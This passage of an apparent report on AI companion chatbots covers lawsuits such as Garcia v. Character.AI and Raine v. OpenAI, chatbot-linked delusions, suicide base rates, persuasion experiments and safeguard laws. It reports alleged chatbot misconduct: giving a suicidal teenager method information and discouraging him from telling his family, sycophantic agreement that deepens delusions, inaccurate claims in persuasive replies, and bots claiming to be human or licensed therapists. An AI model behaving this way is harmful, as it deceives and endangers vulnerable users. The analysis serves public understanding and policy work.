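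Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss the case on 20 May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

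The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said it first had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which American courts protect as speech, but did not explain how the two were alike. Conway cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the qualifier matters, because Conway left open whether the output was speech.

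The defendants also argued that the app was not a product and that product liability law therefore did not apply. Courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products, so Conway allowed these claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction suits the consumer-protection critics, who mainly object to what sellers build. But it is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because Conway listed the characters' human mannerisms among the design choices, and a character shows those mannerisms through its words.

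Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander had proposed a similar standard for persuasive technology in 1999.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

No court tested Garcia's allegations. The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, and on 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again. Moen reports that three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won, so the settlements are weak evidence about what caused the deaths.

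Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances suggest that it would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

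The company is trying to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Anyone with an unsettled claim may therefore have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. If the court approves the sale after a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, the buyer will also receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18.

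### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and that within months it had become his closest confidant. They allege that when he wrote about suicide, ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources but kept the conversation going, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger. When he said he was close to his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side that Adam let him see.

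The Raines blame specific features of GPT-4o, including its memory of personal details, its humanlike manner, its flattery and its constant availability. They allege that OpenAI intended these features to create dependence, and that it cut short safety testing to beat competitors. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

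The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. A jury would have to decide whether those answers came from a defect in the product and whether they contributed to his death.

The Raines' case is a stronger challenge than Garcia's to the view that disclosure is enough. The Raines allege that Adam believed he had a genuine bond with ChatGPT, but they do not allege that he thought it was human. ChatGPT was also not sold as a companion, so a law limited to companion apps might not have covered it.

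### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. They also allege that the company used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent.

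The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single argument repeated in eight courts than to independent investigations. But they can avoid the hardest problem in the family cases, which is proving that a company's product caused a particular death. A state can generally win a consumer-protection case by showing that the company misled the public.

The states want civil penalties and stronger protection for young users. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can guarantee they will stay aligned with human values, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). That demand has little to do with teenagers who confide in a chatbot, and it would be a remarkable order from a consumer-protection court.

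Private suits against OpenAI are also increasing. California courts have grouped many of them into a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Delusions

Some of the suits concern delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

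In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief held with great conviction despite strong evidence against it. Weizenbaum meant something much milder when he wrote in 1976 that ELIZA could cause "delusional thinking" in normal people. He was describing emotional involvement with a program, and he did not report that anyone became unable to function in daily life. ELIZA mostly returned the user's own words, so it could hardly have built up a delusion, whereas a language model can add names, reasons and a plan to one.

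Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. Reports of such cases followed in 2025. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen 12 patients that year whose psychosis involved AI. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed more than a dozen reported cases, mostly from the news. They found clear delusions, often about a spiritual awakening or a conscious AI, but not the hallucinations and disordered thought typical of schizophrenia.

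In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot's part is hard to isolate.

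Østergaard and his colleagues then searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region. They found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Other patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms. The true number of harmful cases is probably higher, because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. But the records cannot establish that chatbots made anyone worse, because people who are becoming manic often sleep little and write a great deal, and may turn to a chatbot because it is always available.

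### How constant agreement could strengthen a delusion

The leading proposed mechanism is sycophancy. A user mentions a suspicion, and the model agrees and adds a supporting detail. That reply becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so later replies tend to build on it. The user returns with a firmer version of the belief, and the model agrees with that too.

The user mistakenly treats the agreement as evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, or odds of 1 to 9. He consults a sensible friend who would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 40% of the time if he were wrong. The friend's agreement should double his odds. If five such friends independently agreed, his odds would rise to 32 to 9, a probability of 78%.

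Now suppose he asks a chatbot that would agree 95% of the time if he were right and 90% of the time if he were wrong. Each agreement should multiply his odds by only about 1.06. Even if he could count five agreements as independent, they should raise his probability from 10% to about 13%. If he gives them the weight he would give his friends' agreement, he will wrongly end up at 78%.

A chatbot's agreement could plausibly contribute to delusions, and Cheng's experiments on quarrels show that flattering replies can make ordinary people surer of themselves. But becoming surer that a friend was at fault is very different from psychosis, and nobody could ethically run an experiment to test whether flattery can lead to psychosis. It also remains unclear whether agreement can create a delusion in a healthy person or mainly strengthens one that has already begun.

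### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column shows OpenAI's percentages as numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
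| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small change in its method could change the numbers considerably. The numbers measure how many troubled people use ChatGPT, not how many became troubled because of it. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis.

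Even if a chatbot answered 99% of the suicidal users well, 12,000 people a week would get a bad answer.

### How many deaths would happen anyway?

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 90,000 out of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 250 a day, even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. The true figure could be well above or below this, because users differ from other people in age, country and health.

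Some of those people will have told a chatbot how they felt. If one in 20 did, and the chatbot changed nothing, there would still be 4,500 deaths a year with a distressing conversation on record. The table uses invented numbers to compare this case with two others.

| Effect of chatbots | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Total deaths among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Harmful on balance | 2,000 | 500 | 91,500 |
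| Helpful on balance | 500 | 2,000 | 88,500 |

A few dozen lawsuits could arise in any of these worlds. In the third, chatbots save 1,500 lives a year on balance, yet 500 families have lost someone because of a chatbot. People whose lives a chatbot saved have no reason to sue, and most will never appear in any record.

The same problem affects the cases involving teenagers. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, about 1,950 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the Common Sense Media survey, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. If companions had no effect and their users were no unhappier than other teenagers, about 1,400 such deaths a year would still involve someone who had tried one. Likewise, roughly 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, or about 270,000 in a billion.

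Counting cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. It also cannot rule out harm, because 1,500 extra deaths would change the total by less than 2%, and suicide rates often move that much from one year to the next for other reasons.

An individual case can still show that a product is dangerous. If a transcript shows a chatbot giving a suicidal child information about methods, the company should fix that whatever the chatbot's average effect, just as a carmaker should fix faulty brakes even if the car is safer than most. A jury also has to decide about one death, not the suicide rate, and a transcript can be strong evidence of what happened in the last weeks of someone's life.

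### Data that could settle it

The best evidence would come from a chatbot company that gave a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a year before the rest. With a billion users, about 45,000 people in each half would die by suicide that year if the safeguard had no effect, and the two totals would typically differ by about 300 by chance. A safeguard that prevented 2% of the deaths in its half would save about 900 people, which is enough to detect.

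This would show whether the safeguard saves lives, but not whether chatbots as a whole increase deaths. It would also require knowing which users have died, which companies normally don't. An independent body could link accounts to death and hospital records without giving the company the medical details or the researchers the conversations. Denmark and its neighbours would be sensible places to start because they already keep such records for their whole populations, though those populations are too small for a study to detect a 2% change in deaths. Hospital admissions for self-harm are much more common and would give an earlier answer.

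Service outages could help answer the broader question of whether chatbots cause harm, because users do not choose when outages happen. If heavy users had fewer crises than usual during outages, and light users did not, that would be evidence of harm. But most outages last only hours, and some harms may take months to develop.

A less expensive way to start studying delusions would be for psychiatric hospitals to ask every new patient the same questions about chatbot use and, with the patient's consent, request the transcripts. The dates could show whether the delusion or the heavy use came first. Researchers would also need the same information from people of similar age and background who did not become ill, since chatbot use may be just as common among them.

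## Do machines persuade better than people, and is emotion the reason?

Until recently, machines were no better than people at changing someone's mind. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments and found artificial communicators about as persuasive as human ones on most measures. By the spring of 2026, language models were beating champion debaters in typed conversation. In experiments on political opinion, most of the machine's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes, some of which are false. Many of the critics in this history had instead expected a machine's apparent feelings to give it power over people.

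### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Two AI risk researchers set out the modern warning before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected slow progress, improving defences and a decline in society's ability to reason together, "but not a massive one". Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, was unsure whether persuasion was a separate threat or one of many factors in how the world might change. Barnes thought the bigger danger might come once AI did what it was told, if people were still not wise enough to use persuasive machines well. Neither forecast is precise enough to be refuted by an experiment.

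In October 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He did not say whether "superhuman" meant better than most people or better than the best. By October 2025 he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

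In late 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, left persuasion out.

Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also pointed out that it already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views. I-COM's *OpenAI* explains that the company would now rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release, instead of assessing each model's persuasiveness beforehand. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI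 might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework, and one that other labs' frameworks lacked.

OpenAI's criteria suit weapons better than persuasion, which may do harm gradually through millions of small changes of mind. But a ban on political manipulation does not cover a model that becomes more persuasive without anyone intending it, the possibility that worried Altman.

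### What a percentage point means

Most experiments on political persuasion measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rate their agreement with a policy, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with an AI about something neutral.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, then the persuaded group finishes at 63 and the control group at 51. The effect is the difference between the two final averages, 12 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's average removes any change that would have happened without persuasion.

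When the outcome is an opinion, an effect of 12 points is the average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or one person in five might have moved by 60 while the others stayed where they were. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 12 points means 12 more signatures for every 100 people.

### Debates, quizzes and elections

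Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants whose GPT-4 opponent had this information had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than participants who debated a human without it. Headlines reported these odds, 1.81 to 1, as GPT-4 winning 64.4% of the time when it and a human were not equally persuasive.

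Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human. The original paper concluded that personalization made the difference, but it contained a calculation error. According to *Author Correction* (2026), the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was not statistically significant when the two were compared directly. The experiment still shows that a 2023 model could beat ordinary people in a debate, but not that it did so by using personal information about them.

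Participants in a debate have little reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were promoting, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67.5% of questions and with human persuaders on 59.9%.

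Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. On questions where a persuader tried to mislead people, they got 62% right with a human and 55% with Claude. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did no better than humans overall but was also better than them at misleading people.

Elections are a harder test of persuasion because people usually know whom they support. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in three countries talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland reports that these effects were about four times as large as those of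 traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The result is more impressive because they had been warned, but less relevant to real campaigns, where few people would agree to such a conversation. Advertisements persuade people less but reach millions who never asked to see them.

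### Against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with a human or a leading language model, without being told which.

The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders and gave them an incentive to do well. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the best persuaders, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues. Canvassers from a fundraising firm also took part, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

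| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
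| Language models | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the 275 members of the public and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

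The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

"Superhuman" is therefore a fair description of these models as persuaders by text, though at human speed they were only as good as a champion. The advantage might disappear in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, but the experiments did not test speech.

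### How much of it lasts

About a third of the effect on American voters remained more than a month later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

The effects measured in the debater experiments had mostly faded five to ten months later. When participants were contacted again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. A single conversation with the AI therefore has a small but real lasting effect. Nobody has tested over months whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

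### Facts, personal data and feeling

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* is the best guide to what makes a chatbot persuasive, because it varied so many factors at once. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
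| A system that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Personalization added little, whether the model was given information about the user or further trained on such data. The published version of the study gives a baseline of 8.5 points without personalization, which Hackenburg and colleagues found personalization improved by about one-twentieth. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the much larger British study. But the personal data in these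 studies was little more than what a survey form collects. A companion that someone has confided in for two years has far more information, and these results do not show how persuasive that could make it.

Factual claims seem to have changed opinions the most. In the 2025 study of eight persuasive strategies, the strategies that led the model to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. In the debater experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of conversations. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant. This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims independently.

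In the 2025 study, emotional techniques were less persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade. Two of its strategies came from research on empathy and values: deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's own experiences without judging them, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. Human persuaders were also no more persuasive when they said they had relied on stories, values or careful listening. In the debates with GPT-4, the humans told more stories and expressed more support and trust, while GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts.

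Participants found the slowed-down models more human than the fast ones but were less persuaded by them. This suggests that seeming human is not the main source of a machine's influence.

Confident language may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and that this partly accounted for its success. The positive or negative tone of its messages did not help explain its lead. However, the models in the debater experiments used fewer such words than their human rivals and still won, so confident language cannot be the general explanation.

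### More claims, less truth

In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

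That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 points lower. OpenAI was presumably trying to make a better general assistant. Altman later worried about this kind of accidental persuasion, and a test before release could have detected it.

Falsehood does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. More likely, a model told to produce many facts starts to include false ones. People hardly notice them. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

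It is unclear whether this is manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) doubts that a clear line separates rational from manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. The experiments cannot distinguish someone who used their judgment and was convinced by several good arguments from someone who gave in without using it, because 37 claims in a quarter of an hour must add up to something.

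These results support Weizenbaum's 1966 warning about misplaced belief better than the later warnings about affection, because people believed false claims from a fluent machine about as readily as true ones. The findings also fit two of the advantages Fogg listed in 2003, handling huge volumes of data and scaling. Scheutz's fear that a robot would exploit its owner's affection may still be right, but experiments with strangers could not have shown it.

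### Getting people to act

Emotion is more likely to matter when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

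The second experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act produced a rise of 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies produced 23.7. An approach designed to arouse emotion also worked, though it was not among the top three. The gains came mainly from prompting people who already supported the cause to act.

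The debater team also tested donations. Participants who talked with an AI about Save the Children gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so warmth may have contributed, although people might also give kinder ratings to a partner who just convinced them. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

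In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from options of which a fifth were sponsored. Between 22% and 61% of people chose a sponsored book, depending on how the system promoted them, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. This range suggests that a seller's instructions to a chatbot can greatly affect what people choose, at least for a purchase as minor as a book.

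### When the persuader is no longer a stranger

All these experiments measured influence by a partner the participant had just met. A companion chatbot may have months of shared history with its user, and there is much less evidence about how much that history adds to its influence. The farewell study showed that a few words can delay someone's departure, but its participants had known the chatbot for only minutes. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendly model increased attachment, but being attached to a model does not necessarily mean obeying it.

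There are reasons to expect influence to grow. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective between people who already know each other. A companion chatbot can also return to a subject every day, so its effect might fade less than it does after a single conversation.

In the quiz experiment, by contrast, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less willing to follow it afterwards. A user can learn to distrust a companion in the same way if its advice turns out badly, but much of what a companion says is hard to check, such as a claim that the user's friend does not really care about them.

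Romance fraud is the clearest example of a long relationship that exists to extract money. A scammer courts someone online for weeks or months and then asks for a loan or recommends a fake investment. Such relationships do not require a modern language model. In the mid-2000s the psychologist Robert Epstein, an expert on conversational programs, exchanged emails for months with a supposed Russian woman before realizing that she was a chatbot.

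Large-scale fraud used to need a large staff, but language models can now write much of what the staff used to type. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-fraud operations and found that these operations already used language models widely. They also ran a week-long experiment in which participants chatted with a human operator and a language model without knowing which was which. The participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human.

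This is the most direct evidence that a machine can build trust over several days and then use it. However, a week is short compared with real fraud, and agreeing to a researcher's request is much easier than handing over one's savings. We also do not know how much money victims have lost because of chatbots in particular, since victims can report a loss but usually cannot tell who or what wrote the messages.

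## What became of the proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards that critics proposed between 1976 and 2016 are now law somewhere, usually in a weaker form and after a long wait. The most widely adopted ones require little more than a notice or a crisis-line number. Some American states went much further for children in 2026. Proposals to let outsiders test chatbots, or to publish what went wrong with them, have mostly failed.

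The table shows the number of years from an early, clear proposal to the adoption of the first binding rule. Some of these proposals were closer to objections than to draft laws, and someone may have made the same suggestion earlier. The entries include Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor who argued that companies holding people's secrets should owe them loyalty, and the 42 state attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 with a list of demands.

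| Safeguard | Early proposal | First binding rule | Years | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | British robotics principles, 2010 | California, 2018, for sales and votes only | 8 | Law in the EU and in 12 US states' companion laws |
| Repeated reminders | Scheutz, by 2011 | New York, 2025 | 14 | Every three hours for all users in New York |
| Ban on manipulation | Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 25 | In force, but only where significant harm is likely |
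| Role prohibition | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Nevada and Illinois, 2025 | 49 | At least eight states have laws on AI therapy |
| Protection of minors | Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010 | Italy's order against Replika, 2023 | 13 | In 10 of the 12 state companion laws |
| Limits on simulated feeling | Sparrow, 2002 | California and New York, 2026 | 24 | For children only, from 2027 |
| Independent trials before release | Attorneys general, 2025 | None | – | Companies assess their own products |
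| Public register of incidents | Attorneys general, 2025 | None | – | Complaint channels and yearly counts |
| Duty of loyalty | Balkin, 2014 | None | – | A proposal |
| Design standards | BS 8611, 2016, and IEEE 7014, 2024 | None | – | Voluntary |

### Disclosure

In 2010, two British research councils convened experts who wrote five principles for robotics. The fourth was that nobody should design a robot deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that its machine nature should be transparent. The principles had no legal force. In 2015, the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law he called Turing's Red Flag, after the Victorian rule that someone carrying a red flag had to walk ahead of a road locomotive. It would require designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and the systems to identify themselves at the start of every interaction.

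California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, was much narrower. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An earlier draft covered bots in general, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that it threatened anonymous speech, since people accused of being bots might have to reveal who they were. This was a good objection to regulating accounts on social networks, but it doesn't apply to a company's own chatbot, where nobody's anonymity is at stake.

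Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to Walsh's idea. Companies must design AI systems to let people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Act's disclosure rules are now in effect. In the United States, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 new state laws, all of which include a disclosure rule. Three of those laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

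Under the exception for obvious cases, a company that advertises its companion app as an "AI friend" may have to do very little, because it can argue that users already know they are talking to an AI.

### A reminder every three hours

Scheutz suggested that a robot should keep signalling that it was a machine without feelings, rather like the health warning on a packet of cigarettes. New York was first to require something similar. Legislators passed its AI companion law as part of the state budget (WSKG, 2025), and it came into force on 5 November 2025. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion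 Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

California's SB 243 began with the same rule, but amendments removed most of it. One version required reminders every three hours for all users, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A later version required them only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled (California Legislature). The final law required the three-hour reminder only for users whom the operator knew to be minors (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

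Three hours is a long gap between reminders. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night will see one notice a day in New York, and an adult doing the same in California may see none. This is less of a loss than it seems, since reminders may not work at all, but we won't learn much about whether they do from a rule that heavy users can avoid without trying.

California's next law leaves a six-month gap in which the state will require no regular reminders for anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, in September 2026. Its final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. The text sets no later date for the deletion, so those rules end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement, an AI notice that operators must repeat "periodically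 during extended interactions", starts on 1 July.

### Chatbots that claim to be human

In early November 2026, Andelka Phillips, who teaches law at the University of Leicester, asked seven chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* that five said they were. One on the app Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood", one on Kindroid claimed to have been born human, and one on Nomi said it was "definitely" human as far as it could tell. The other two were characters on Character.AI, including an Oscar Wilde character that also claimed to feel pain and joy. A second Nastia chatbot and Pi, a general assistant, said they were not human.

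These exchanges do not show that any company broke the law. Most disclosure rules require the operator to display a notice, and the screenshots' text does not show whether one appeared elsewhere on the page. A company can comply with a line of small print even if its character insists it is human. Of the 12 state laws, only Washington's will require companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, starting in 2027. Several others require this for minors. If Phillips was in England at the time, these laws may not have covered her at all.

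Seven conversations are also too few to show how common the problem is. Someone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde is unlikely to think he is alive. The Nastia reply is worse because it did not come from a chatbot playing a famous dead writer, and it included a question about whether the user had been "talking to some sketchy characters lately". Walsh's proposal would have covered this case because he wanted the machine itself to be hard to mistake for a person, but the laws that followed mostly regulate the notice that accompanies it.

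False credentials raise a similar problem. In June 2025 a large group of organizations complained to the Federal Trade Commission about therapy-themed characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* describes bots that claimed to be licensed therapists. A user may know that such a "therapist" is software and still think somebody has checked its qualifications.

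Official evidence of compliance is thin. Under SB 243, companies do not have to send their first annual reports to the state until July 2027. TechNet, a technology trade group, used this to argue against Adam's Law, telling legislators that there was "no empirical record" for judging whether SB 243 was working. That was true, but requiring a record before strengthening a law would give companies a reason to prevent one from appearing.

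### Europe's ban on manipulation

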